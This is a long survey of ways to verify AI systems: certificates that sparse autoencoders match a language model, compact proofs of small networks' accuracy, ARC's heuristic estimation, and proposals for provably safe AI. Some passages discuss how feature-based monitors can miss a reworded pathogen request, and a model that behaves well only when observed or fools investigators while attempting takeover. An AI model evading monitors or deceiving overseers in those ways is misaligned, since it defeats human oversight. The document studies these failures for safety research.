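Provable circuits have so far come from networks with a few dozen parts. People who study language models more often read features from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which approximates the model's activations using a few directions from a large dictionary. If the SAE's "pathogen" feature is active, they conclude that the model is representing pathogens. This conclusion treats the SAE as a stand-in for the model, so it depends on how closely the two match.

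Two certificates from 2026 address whether a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can stand in for the language model. One uses the SAE's reconstruction to bound how badly the model predicts ordinary text on average. The other bounds the SAE's largest error on any activation in a region around one sentence.

### Running the model on the reconstruction

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, replace the activation at a chosen layer with the SAE's reconstruction and let the model's own later layers finish the computation. They call the result a proxy. If the SAE has lost information that the later layers need, the proxy will predict the next token less well than the original model. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves a guarantee about new classifiers fitted to the reconstruction, which does not imply that the model's own later layers can use the reconstruction.

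The loss for a token is −log₂ of the probability that the predictor gave it, so a token with a probability of 1/8 has a loss of 3 bits. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal average this loss over 32-token pieces of English web text. Statistical bounds need the loss to have an upper limit, and this one has none. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal therefore average the model's probabilities with those of a uniform guess over the vocabulary, a method from *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2023). This smoothing keeps the loss for Meta's Llama-3-8B between about 1 and 18 bits.

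Guessing tokens uniformly at random has a loss of 16.97 bits. A bound at or above that is vacuous, because the model could still be no better than random guessing. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and Amos, 2024) gives non-vacuous bounds for models with up to 70 billion parameters, without using an SAE.

The bound that goes through the SAE takes three steps. R stands for the expected loss on new text from the same source.

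1. On any text, the model's loss is at most the proxy's loss plus the absolute difference between the two. Averaging over texts gives R(model) ≤ R(proxy) + ε, where ε is the average difference, called the reconstruction gap.
2. The proxy keeps the 64 most active features for each token. On a separate set of texts, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal collect every feature that is ever among those 64, and build a restricted proxy that can use only this pool. The two proxies agree on any text that needs no other features. On the rest, a share η of texts, their losses can differ by at most the width of the loss range, which is 16.97 bits. Therefore R(proxy) ≤ R(restricted proxy) + 16.97η.
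3. All three quantities come from a sample of N texts, so the bound needs an allowance for sampling error. At 95% confidence it comes to about 75/√N bits.

Together these give

R(model) ≤ restricted proxy's measured loss + measured ε + 16.97 × measured η + 75/√N.

At layer 30 of Llama-3-8B, the restricted proxy's loss is 6.206 bits and the gap is 0.915 bits. Only 0.29% of texts need a feature outside the pool, which adds 0.05 bits. These add up to 7.17 bits, and the bound falls toward that total as N grows. With 10,000 texts, the allowance adds another 0.75 bits, bringing the bound to 7.92 bits, far below 16.97.

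### How little "non-vacuous" requires

Measuring the model's loss directly is a much easier way to bound it. On the same 10,000 texts, the loss is 5.29 bits, and adding a sampling allowance of 0.21 gives a bound of 5.50. This is tighter than the 7.92 obtained through the SAE, but it doesn't depend on the SAE and would be the same if the SAE's dictionary contained random numbers. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal accept the looser bound because they want to know whether the SAE preserves enough of the model's predictive behaviour for a bound through it to remain informative.

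The standard is lenient, however. The proxy's loss exceeds the model's by roughly the reconstruction gap, and the bound adds the gap again, so the floor is about 5.29 bits plus twice the gap. That total stays below 16.97 bits if the gap is under about 5.8 bits. A proxy could therefore pass while typically giving the actual next token nearly 60 times less probability than the model does.

The table shows the results by layer. The last two columns compare the proxy with the model directly. HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the most plausible of four endings to a passage. Llama-3-8B itself scores 63%.

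| Layer | Restricted proxy's loss | Gap | Texts needing other features | Floor of the bound | Same top token as the model | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15.71 | 10.42 | 0.9% | 26.29 | 1% | 27% |
| 8 | 15.15 | 9.86 | 1.4% | 25.24 | 0% | 25% |
| 12 | 12.13 | 6.84 | 2.0% | 19.32 | 15% | 31% |
| 16 | 10.72 | 5.45 | 5.2% | 17.05 | 18% | 40% |
| 20 | 8.73 | 3.45 | 2.0% | 12.52 | 36% | 44% |
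| 24 | 7.90 | 2.61 | 1.2% | 10.72 | 47% | 54% |
| 28 | 7.84 | 2.56 | 0.9% | 10.55 | 50% | 56% |
| 30 | 6.21 | 0.92 | 0.3% | 7.17 | 67% | 58% |

At layers 4 to 16 the floor is above 16.97, so adding test texts cannot make the bound informative. Layer 16's floor is too high only because of the features outside the pool, and collecting the pool from more text might bring it below 16.97. But this would matter little, because the layer's proxy matches the model's top token only 18% of the time. Layer 20's floor is below 16.97, yet its proxy usually predicts a different token from the model. Even at layer 30, the proxy's top token differs from the model's a third of the time.

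A bound on the gap itself would be easier to interpret, because it would describe the SAE and readers could judge it without reference to random guessing. The same statistical inequality, applied to 10,000 texts at layer 30, shows with 95% confidence that the expected gap is at most 1.12 bits.

Even with a gap of zero, the proxy and the model could make different predictions, because the loss depends only on the probability of the token that actually came next. If that token is "quiet" and both give it 10%, their losses are equal even if one gives "silent" 80% and the other gives "loud" 80%. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal measure a divergence between the full sets of probabilities, which falls from 12.05 bits at layer 4 to 1.11 bits at layer 30, but their theorem does not bound it.

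The Llama SAE may be somewhat better than these results suggest. Its makers trained it to use 192 features per token, but Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal kept only 64 to compare it with SAEs for other models. The results also depend on the model. On GPT-2 small, the choice of layer made little difference to the bound.

### Rare features hardly affect an average

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal also tried leaving rare features out of the pool at layer 30. When they kept only features that had appeared at least 50 times, the pool shrank from 99.7% of the dictionary to 86%, and 89% of texts then needed a feature that was no longer in the pool. The restricted proxy's loss rose from 6.2064 bits to 6.2065.

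The bound became vacuous, with a floor of 22.1 bits, because it treats every text with a missing feature as if the loss had changed by the maximum amount. However, removing an eighth of the dictionary barely changed the measured loss, even though an auditor looking for signs of a rare request, such as one for help with a pathogen, may depend on the removed features.

Any average can hide a rare, large error. If a proxy matched the model perfectly on 999 texts out of 1,000 and was as wrong as possible on the last, the average gap would be only 0.017 bits. The guarantee also covers only the kind of text sampled. Replacing 15% of the tokens with random ones left the bounds non-vacuous, but on entirely random tokens they became vacuous for all three models tested.

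### The largest error near one sentence

Ladner and Althoff look for the worst case instead. They take a sentence and a set of paraphrases, run them all through the model and record the activations at one word. The region H is the smallest box, with a range for each coordinate, that contains these activations. An SAE is δ-equivalent to the model on H if

|hᵢ − SAE(h)ᵢ| ≤ δ for every activation h in H and every coordinate i.

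The same definition applies to transcoders, which imitate what one of the model's sublayers computes instead of reproducing its activations. A verifier proves an upper limit on the worst error, and a search for activations that cause large errors gives a lower limit, so the true value lies between the two.

For the SAE at layer 1 of GPT-2, the proved δ was typically below 1, about as much as the paraphrases themselves could change an activation. The proved limits were larger at later layers. The errors found by searching grew too, so loose proofs were not the only cause. At layer 1 of Llama 3.2 1B, the median worst error lies between 0.06 and 0.23 when the paraphrases change one word, and between 0.19 and 1.94 when they reword the whole sentence.

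Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal found later layers of Llama-3-8B easier to certify, which seems to contradict this, but the two papers use different measures that can disagree. Ladner and Althoff's δ is an absolute difference. Activations tend to grow through a network as each block adds its output to them, so the same relative error gives a larger δ in a later layer. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal measure the damage to the final prediction, and an early error has more layers in which to grow. They found that errors at layers 4 and 8 grew sharply within one or two blocks, while errors from layer 24 onwards hardly grew.

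### Training an SAE to be easier to verify

Ladner and Althoff then retrained the layer-6 SAE for GPT-2 with an extra loss term that penalises the size of the set of possible errors. The median proved δ fell by about 90%, to roughly 50. The new SAE was also sparser, averaging 14 active features per input instead of 74.

A δ of 50 is still large. The boxes typically extend only 0.69 from their centres, so the proof allows an error about 70 times as large as the changes it is supposed to cover. Another experiment, with fixed-size boxes, shows the downside of the retraining. The table gives the median proved δ.

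| Distance from centre to edge of box | Original SAE | Retrained SAE |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 11 | 30 |
| 0.05 | 68 | 40 |
| 0.1 | 320 | 95 |
| 0.5 | 51,200 | 18,102 |

In the smallest boxes, the retrained SAE has a worse guarantee than the original. Ladner and Althoff attribute this to a trade-off between accuracy on ordinary inputs and robustness, and acknowledge that the retrained SAE reconstructs unaltered sentences less accurately. Someone who only wants to explain a particular unaltered sentence might reasonably prefer the original SAE.

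### Which features survive a paraphrase

Because an auditor reads features rather than reconstruction errors, Ladner and Althoff compare the 20 most active features on the original sentence with the 20 most active elsewhere in its box. They measure overlap with the Jaccard index, which is the number of features in both lists divided by the number in at least one. If the lists share s features, the index is s/(40 − s), so an index of 0.37 corresponds to about 11 shared features. The table gives the lowest overlap they found by searching the box, averaged over each model's layers.

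| SAE for | One word replaced | All earlier content words replaced | Sentence reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.20 |

In one example on Gemma 2 2B, the prompt was a request about culturing a sample, and four of the eight most active features had biological labels. At the worst point found in the box, none of those four remained in the top eight. A monitor that relied on them would have missed the request.

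This example is less alarming than it sounds, because the search covered activations rather than sentences. A 2,304-dimensional box contains many combinations of values that no paraphrase produces. The result shows that the box contains an activation without the biological features, but not that any real rewording would produce it.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, tested whether SAE features stay active on actual paraphrases of a text. They trained SAEs for GPT-2 to keep the k highest-scoring features per token. At k = 32, a rare feature that was active on a text stayed active on 64.5% of that text's paraphrases. At k = 128, this fell to 49.7%, because more of the rare features were so close to the cutoff that a small change could push them below it. Common features were much more stable.

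The larger k also made the reconstruction more accurate. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal found that keeping more features generally made the model easier to certify, so someone who chose k to get the best average-case bound could end up with less dependable rare features. The experiments differ, though, because Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal changed k without retraining the SAE. Huang and colleagues partly fixed the problem with rare features by adding a training term that keeps a text's active features ranked above their competitors when the text is paraphrased. This raised the stability of rare features by 8.8 percentage points with little change in reconstruction.

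### Proving that a feature stays on the list

A search can only show that the overlap can fall at least this far. To prove that it can't fall further, Ladner and Althoff calculate the range of values each feature can take over the box. A feature is certain to stay in the top 20 if fewer than 20 others can reach its lowest value.

Suppose an auditor reads only the top two features, A and B. Over the box, A ranges from 8 to 10, B from 5 to 7 and C from 3 to 6. No other feature reaches 8, so A always stays in the top two. Both A and C can exceed B's lowest value of 5, so B might drop out. The method therefore certifies one of the two original features, which guarantees an index of at least 1/3. This bound is sound but pessimistic, since B's lowest value and C's highest may never occur at the same activation.

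On the layer-6 SAE for GPT-2, this method could guarantee only two or three of the top 20 features, even after retraining. Ladner and Althoff think the model itself is largely responsible, noting that GPT-2 changed its next-token prediction on 21% of one-word paraphrases. A faithful stand-in should show different features when the model's computation changes, so low overlap does not always mean the SAE is flawed. An SAE could also have perfect overlap and reveal nothing about the model, if its built-in offsets kept the same 20 harmless features on for every input. Ladner and Althoff therefore certify δ as well as the overlap.

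Their explanation is plausible but unproven. The guarantee could also be low because the box includes activations that no sentence produces, or because the method is conservative.

### One layer at a time

The proofs also may not cover every paraphrase of a sentence. Ladner and Althoff build each layer's box from the activations of paraphrases they ran, instead of deriving it from the set of all allowed inputs. The proof holds for every activation in the box, but another paraphrase could produce an activation outside it.

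Ladner and Althoff propose to close this gap by verifying the model block by block. If every possible output of one block lies within the next block's box, the proofs combine into a guarantee for the whole model. At layer 6 of GPT-2, the current boxes are about five times too small. Enlarging them would greatly increase δ. In the experiment with fixed boxes, increasing the distance from centre to edge fivefold, from 0.1 to 0.5, raised the retrained SAE's median δ from 95 to 18,102. They suggest giving the verifier more time and retraining the language model itself to be more robust, but leave this to future work.

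### Labels and causes

Neither certificate covers a feature's label. Both depend only on the numbers the SAE produces, so swapping the labels "pathogen" and "workplace" would not change any bound.

A good reconstruction is weak evidence that an SAE's features are the right ones. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained four SAE designs on synthetic activations with 3,200 known features, some much rarer than others. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features and the best recovered 43%. On real language models, SAEs with one component fixed at, or kept close to, random values explained 79% of the variance and scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 85% and 0.90 for ordinary SAEs.

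Automatic labelling also can't settle whether a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can stand in for the language model. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained SAEs on language models with random parameters. In many settings, the features' labels scored about as well as those for trained models.

Neither certificate establishes that a feature causes the behaviour. Establishing that would require intervening on the feature itself, as it would for the neurons that sparse probes pick out. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal intervene on the model, but they replace the whole activation at once, so their bound gives no information about any single feature.

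Features that respond to a concept in the input often don't make the model produce it. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) scored features of Gemma 2 models on how well they tracked words in the input and how strongly they promoted words in the output. Few scored highly on both. One feature at layer 8 responded strongly to the word "primary", but amplifying it moderately had no meaningful effect on the text, and amplifying it further made the model repeat "school".

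Features that track the input were mostly in early layers, and features that drive the output were mostly in late ones. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal's bounds for Llama-3-8B are also best in the late layers. In one of their examples, the model has to complete an argument that a violinist is "not completely silent". At layer 24, the most active features include one for "silent, silence, quiet". At layer 12, where the model might still be computing the answer, the proxy predicts an exclamation mark and the top features are unrelated to the argument. For this model, an average-case certificate may therefore be easiest to get in layers where the features mostly show what the model is about to write, and hardest in layers where they might show how it reached its answer.

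Changing one feature at a time can also miss a cause. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) suppressed three features of the language model Qwen3-1.7B that seemed to concern philosophy and wonder. Suppressing any one of them left a soup recipe and instructions for changing a tyre intact, but suppressing all three replaced the content of both with placeholder text. No one would have expected this from the features' labels.

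Ladner and Althoff warn that even a faithful SAE may have too few features to represent something unsafe, in which case an auditor reading the list of active features would not see it.

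## Using an explanation to prove how accurate a model is

An explanation can also help prove something about the model itself. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) worked out how some small transformers operate and used this to prove that each one answers at least a certain share of questions correctly. The guarantee is about the model's behaviour, and the explanation makes the proof shorter.

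### A network that finds the largest of four numbers

Each network takes four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and should output the largest. It has one attention layer with a single attention head, plus the tables that turn numbers into vectors and back. Gross and colleagues trained 151 copies from different random starting points. There are 64^4 = 16,777,216 possible inputs, few enough to test them all. On average, the copies were correct on 99.92% of them.

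All the copies work in much the same way. They attend more to larger numbers and copy whatever they attend to into the output. On average, a number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as a number that is smaller by one. If the input is a 50 and three 40s, the 50 gets practically all the attention. If it is a 50 and three 49s, the 50 gets 3.4/(3.4 + 3), or 53%, which is more than the three 49s combined.

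Other parts of the network matter little. Removing the effect of position on attention barely changed the accuracy, and the direct path, which carries the last number to the output without passing through attention, contributes almost nothing. Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but only one input in 7,000 consists entirely of such numbers.

### From the mechanism to a proof

Each proof combines a calculation C, which takes a network's weights and returns a number, with a mathematical argument that

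C(M) ≤ the accuracy of M

for every network M of this design. Running C on a trained network then gives a lower bound on its accuracy. Because the argument holds for any weights, a mistaken interpretation cannot make the bound false. If a network worked in some other way, C would simply return a low number.

Gross and colleagues wrote 102 versions of C. The simplest version runs the network on every possible input, which gives the exact accuracy but takes about 2^47 arithmetic operations. Adding a fifth number to the input would multiply the number of possible inputs by 64.

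The "cubic" proof relies on attention producing a weighted average. In the input 10, 30, 50, 20, the largest number is 50, the last is 20, and 10 and 30 are distractors. Roughly speaking, if the network is right when both distractors are 10 and when both are 30, it is also right when one is 10 and the other is 30. C therefore needs to check only inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. There are about 87,000 ways to choose these three. C also assumes the worst order for the numbers instead of trying each order.

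The "sub-cubic" proofs avoid going through every combination of three numbers. For the direct path, for example, C can find the most harmful effect any last number could have and assume that effect every time. Gross and colleagues call this pessimal ablation. They set an unexplained part to whatever value does the most damage, rather than to zero or its average.

| Proof | Operations | Proved accuracy |
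|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 2^47 | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 2^25 | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | 2^21 | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, without the averaging step | 2^21 | 34.9% |
| Sub-cubic, with a cruder bound on the direct path | 2^21 | 0.0003% |

The cubic proof takes about four million times fewer operations than trying every input, and it lowers the bound by less than five percentage points. The sub-cubic proof takes 16 times fewer operations than the cubic proof, but it lowers the bound by another 25 points. The bound in the last row is true but vacuous, because it guarantees only about 57 correct answers out of 16.8 million, while random guessing would be right 1.6% of the time.

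The averaging step shows how understanding a network can improve a bound. Suppose a score is the sum of two parts. When y = 1 the parts are 10 and 0, and when y = 2 they are 0 and 10. A third quantity, z, can raise or lower the second part by up to 1. The lowest possible score is therefore 9. Minimising each part separately gives a lower bound of only 0 + (−1) = −1, because it lets y be 1 and 2 at once. Moving the second part's average for each y into the first part makes the first part always 10 and leaves a remainder of at least −1, so the bound becomes 9. The step helps only if the second part depends mainly on y, which is the kind of fact an interpretation provides.

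### The bound as a test of the explanation

Gross and colleagues also counted how many numbers each proof leaves unexplained and takes from measurement. Trying every input leaves 2^30, which is 64 output scores for each input. The cubic proof leaves 2^14 and the sub-cubic one 2^13. The researchers conclude that shorter proofs both require and provide more understanding of the network. Some of the proofs treat attention as if it depended only on the size of the number attended to, and these gave higher, and so tighter, bounds for the copies that fitted this description more closely. Even for the type of proof with the clearest trend, though, the fit accounted for only 41% of the variation.

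This makes a proved bound a good test of an explanation, because anything the explanation leaves out can only lower the score. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) compare four interpretability methods using criteria from the philosophy of science and find compact proofs promising. They want such criteria partly because two teams had published incompatible explanations of the same network, both apparently valid.

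None of the 102 proofs comes with an optimality certificate. A better proof might establish an accuracy above 70.2% with the same number of operations, and nobody has shown how much higher it could go.

### Why small errors become large ones

The attention scores come from multiplying four matrices, and a very simple matrix approximates the product well. Gross and colleagues tried to avoid the work of multiplying the matrices in full by simplifying each one separately and bounding the error that remained. The resulting limit on the combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the accuracy bound trivial. Doing the full multiplication would avoid this problem.

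For example, if 100 errors are each +1 or −1 at random, their sum is typically about 10, but a proof that cannot rule out that they all have the same sign must allow for 100. If this happens at every layer, the allowance grows tenfold relative to the typical error each time, and after five layers it is 100,000 times too large. Gross and colleagues suspect that many networks have no short explanation of why the errors don't build up, in which case a short proof cannot use that fact.

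### Uniform inputs and an exact task

These proofs assume that all 16.8 million inputs are equally likely. The cubic bound of 95.3% allows up to about 787,000 wrong answers. These could include every input made up of numbers below 7, so the bound guarantees nothing about accuracy for someone who uses the network mainly on small numbers.

Gross and colleagues note that the method extends easily to other input distributions, and with a little work to other measures of performance, but someone has to define both formally. That takes one line when the task is to find the largest of four numbers. Nobody has a formal definition of the requests people send to a chatbot, or of a good answer to them.

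### Groups, clocks and crosscoders

Researchers have since applied compact proofs to networks that learned modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, and to others that learned group operations, a broader family of such rules. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) reports that for group operations, a more detailed explanation gave a tighter bound at the same proof length. These networks were small and had exact tasks, and people had to write each proof by hand.

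The same paper describes a way to produce proofs automatically. A crosscoder is similar to a sparse autoencoder, but it reconstructs the activations of many layers from a single list of active features. If it predicted every layer well, one could bound the model's error on a data set by following the reconstruction error from layer to layer:

error at this layer ≤ K × (error at the previous layer) + new error,

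where K limits how much the layer can magnify a difference in its input. If K is 10 and each layer adds an error of 0.01, the bound after four layers is 11.11, over a thousand times the error that any one layer adds.

Much of the new error comes from several features affecting the same neuron. The simplest version of the proof keeps only the strongest feature at each neuron and counts the others as error. In ordinary crosscoders for a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, the strongest feature supplied on average only 30% of the total. Training with an extra penalty raised this to 60% with almost no increase in reconstruction loss, and to 80% with an increase of about 20%.

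The bounds are still vacuous for the whole model, but not within a single MLP layer, the sublayer that processes each token separately. *Interactions between crosscoder features* therefore presents the proof as a procedure that works in principle, and treats the measure of how features interact as its main result.

### Estimates that assume nothing is hidden

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which helped fund the work on compact proofs, doubts that proofs will ever work for large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) argues that a proof has to allow for every way the parts of a network might interact, and that it is very hard to prove that a possible interaction does not occur. Mathematicians have not even proved that the digit 0 makes up a tenth of the digits of π, although nearly everyone expects it to.

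ARC proposes assuming no pattern until somebody points one out, and calls the result a heuristic explanation. For π, one treats the digits as random and estimates a probability of 1/10 for each digit. If someone later finds a pattern in the digits, the estimate changes. ARC produced this kind of estimate for the network that finds the largest of four numbers, and the estimate was much closer to the true accuracy than the proved bounds were.

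To compare heuristic explanations, ARC adds up how surprising the behaviour remains given the explanation and how many coincidences the explanation itself contains. In its example, a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight yes-or-no inputs returns TRUE for all 256 possible inputs. Without an explanation, this is as surprising as 256 coin tosses all coming up heads, or 256 bits. Noticing that the last gate is an OR, which returns TRUE three-quarters of the time on random inputs, adds 1 bit to the score and leaves about 106 bits of surprise. Noticing that one half of the circuit is the exact negation of the other adds 23 bits in total and leaves no surprise, because one of the two halves must always be true. This second explanation is the best one here and amounts to a proof, unlike the first. Like the objective for rule lists, the score balances error against length.

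ARC wants such estimates mainly to find rare disasters. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes a hypothetical detector that reports a catastrophe only if three conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10^−18. Sampling would need about 10^18 runs to estimate this probability, whereas estimating each condition separately takes about three million.

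The example also shows how a heuristic estimate can fail. If the three conditions always occur together, the true probability is one in a million, and the estimate is too low by a factor of a trillion. Missing a connection between two parts can therefore make a dangerous system look safe, and the estimate stays wrong until somebody notices the connection. In a compact proof, the same omission would make the bound looser but never false. The advantage of a heuristic estimate is that it does not have to assume the worst at every step, so it can remain informative where a proof would give a bound of zero.

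### The matching sampling principle

Since 2025, ARC has used random sampling as its standard for a good estimate. Its matching sampling principle is a conjecture about any network M whose output depends on a context c and an input x. It says that for every type of network there is an estimator G, and for every setting of the weights there is an explanation about as long as the list of weights or shorter. Given the explanation, a context and a tolerance ε, G must estimate M's average output over x and meet three conditions:

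- it takes about as much time as running M on 1/ε² inputs;
- its squared error, averaged over random contexts, is at most ε² times M's average variance, which is what 1/ε² random samples would achieve;
- it is "mechanistic".

The contexts are there to prevent cheating. If there were only one question to answer, the explanation could simply contain the answer.

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". In ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), Mike Winer describes it as never assuming that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. Suppose an estimator starts with an estimate of 0 for a network's average output, then runs the network on 100 of its 2^n possible inputs and gets a 1 every time. Extrapolating from the sample would give an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimator must instead give 100/2^n, unless its explanation provides a reason to expect the same output on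 the other inputs. This rule is counterintuitive, but it makes sense if one suspects that a model behaves well only when it is being observed.

Matching sampling is a weak standard for rare events. If an event has a probability of one in a million and ε is 0.01, the second condition allows an error of about one in 100,000, which is ten times the probability. An estimator that always answered "zero" would pass. *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained* makes the same point with a combination lock. ARC hopes that an estimator able to match sampling on every network would do far better than sampling on trained networks, because they have so much structure to exploit. The plan for rare disasters depends on this hope, which is separate from the principle.

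### Wide networks with random weights

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues at ARC, 2026) studies fully connected networks that still have their initial random weights. It gives a way to estimate such a network's average output over normally distributed inputs more efficiently than by sampling.

If a single neuron applies a ReLU to a standard normal input, its average output is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399, so no sampling is needed. An estimate from ten thousand samples would typically be off by about 0.006. Wu and colleagues extend this to whole networks by calculating the cumulants of each layer's activations from those of the layer before. Cumulants are the means, the covariances and higher-order terms that measure how far the distribution is from normal. In a wide random network, each neuron adds up many nearly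 unrelated signals, so the distribution is close to normal and a few terms are enough to describe it.

Wu and colleagues prove that for networks of width n and fixed depth, their method reaches a given small error ε in time proportional to n/ε², whereas sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε². The theorem assumes that the activation functions are polynomials. It bounds the average error over random choices of the weights, so it doesn't guarantee an accurate estimate for any particular network.

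The experiments used the more common ReLU activation. At width 256, the best versions were about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling for networks with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times as efficient for networks with four. For networks with eight, the most detailed versions did worse than sampling. These figures count arithmetic operations, but the current code often takes longer to run than sampling.

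The advantage was larger for rare events. Wu and colleagues changed the last layer so that the average output became the probability of exceeding a threshold, and gave their method about as much computation as 5,695 samples would need. If none of 5,695 samples exceeded the threshold, one could conclude from the rule of three only that the probability was probably below about 1 in 1,900. Their method estimated probabilities near 1 in 570,000 with a relative error of less than 30%. Because they measured relative error, an estimator that always returned zero would have failed.

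### Networks that have learned something

These methods depend on the weights being random. Training can create connections among many neurons at once, which a description limited to a few cumulants would miss. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) compares the task to a proof by induction. Random networks are part of the base case, and the next step is a rule for updating the explanation each time training changes the weights. ARC expects that step to be much harder.

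In 2025 ARC reported a partial solution for networks with one very wide hidden layer in which only the last set of weights is trained. But Winer writes that ARC does not yet fully understand any non-trivial problem of this type. Paul Christiano, who returned to ARC as executive director in 2026, said in the discussion below *Returning to ARC*, "We can't yet succeed even for the simplest networks."

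In the post, Christiano thinks it very likely that everything a network computes has a good explanation. He thinks there is a less than 50% chance that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network. *Returning to ARC* puts the chance of reaching ARC's most ambitious goals in time at about 10%, but argues that the work is still worthwhile because other approaches might all fail together.

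### Objections to ARC's plan

David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, has written a series of posts on obstacles to ARC's plan. One obstacle is that some behaviour has no explanation inside the network. A language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" because its training text did, so an explanation has to take that pairing as given. But an explanation that could also assume "the model behaves well when asked to" would be useless for safety.

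ARC responds by treating the data and the model differently. Winer accepts that we can learn how often people ask a chatbot for homework help only by observation. He thinks learning such facts from samples is safe because nothing has optimised the outside world to fool us, whereas training may have optimised the model to do so. The distinction is good, but ARC has spent very little time working out the details, and a model trained on human writing may not divide neatly into facts about the world and machinery that uses them.

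A commenter on *Returning to ARC* objects that alignment is not a property of a model's computation. Whether an action serves somebody's intentions depends on what the person meant and on the circumstances, and the weights do not determine either. Christiano's plan partly avoids this problem by estimating the probability that an incident would look terrible if people investigated it, rather than asking whether the model is "trying" to do something. That probability should rise when the model starts to attempt a takeover. He concedes that this fails if the model could also fool the investigators. The objection is therefore right that somebody must still define a bad outcome, which Winer calls the most neglected part of ARC's agenda.

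The matching sampling principle lets the estimator use an explanation without checking it. ARC argues that this is acceptable when a program builds the explanation during training, because a guarantee of accuracy on average over training runs is then enough. Making the explanation checkable could multiply the computing time by the number of weights, which ARC considers impractical. This argument is reasonable for a developer who runs both that program and the estimator, but an outside auditor would have to trust an explanation supplied by the developer.

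Auditors could not easily build their own explanation from the finished model either. Most cryptographers believe that one can scramble any program so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing except what it does on each input. A network's weights might obscure its structure in the same way. ARC therefore plans to watch the structure form during training, which an auditor who receives only the trained weights cannot do.

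## Proposals to prove AI systems safe, and theorems about what cannot be proved

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) are more hopeful about proofs than ARC is, partly because they want to prove something different. They want a guarantee about an AI system's effects on the world, which can hold even if nobody understands the network inside. They think developers of sufficiently dangerous systems should have to provide one, just as makers of aircraft and nuclear power plants must meet strict safety standards.

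### World model, specification and verifier

The proposal has three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically what could happen after each thing the AI does. It must cover every future effect that matters to safety and, where possible, allow too many possibilities rather than too few.
- A safety specification states which of those outcomes are acceptable. Ideally, the public decides together how much risk to allow.
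- A verifier proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or proves an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

Suppose a neural network controls the gate of a dam. In the world model, between 0 and 50 units of water flow into the reservoir each hour, and the level changes by the inflow minus the release. The specification requires the level to stay below 1,000. A verifier like those for image classifiers might prove that the network releases at least 50 units whenever the level is above 900. When the level is 900 or less, it can rise by at most 50 in an hour, which takes it no higher than 950. Above 900, it can't rise. A reservoir that starts below 900 therefore never exceeds 950.

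This proof doesn't require a weather forecast, because it covers every inflow in the assumed range. But if a storm brings 80 units an hour, above that range, the dam may overflow even though the proof contains no mistake. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating people the same way. The world model would allow a range of things a person might do, and the verifier would check the specification against all of them.

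The best argument for the proposal is that testing can miss serious failures. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI with early bridge-building. About 25% of bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade. They also point out that a proof is much easier to check than to find, so an untrusted AI could search for the proof and people would only have to trust a checker of a few hundred lines of code.

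Dalrymple and colleagues argue that a guarantee can allow for errors in the model, in reply to the objection that the world is too complex to model. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a property proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. For ε = 1 in 10,000, this bound is 99% after 100 steps but only 37% after 10,000 steps.

They also argue that an AI that could carry out complicated, dangerous plans would show that accurate world models are possible. This is less convincing, because an attacker needs to predict only one route to success, while a guarantee has to cover every route. Even accurate prediction may not be enough. Yu (2026) surveys 163 works in *Towards Safe World Models* and warns that errors in a system's memory, planning or feedback can also lead to unsafe decisions.

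### Dickson's objections

Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that proofs apply to symbols and not to the physical world. Engineers used formal verification to show that bugs wouldn't crash the software of the Perseverance Mars lander, but they proved nothing about the landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes only about a fifth of the risk to software.

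Dickson also thinks the most worrying threats are too complex to model. In his view, predicting precisely how a new virus will affect people would require simulating a human body for years. A leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Measuring the starting conditions would be just as hard. When Google researchers mapped a millionth of a human brain, they produced 1.4 petabytes of data.

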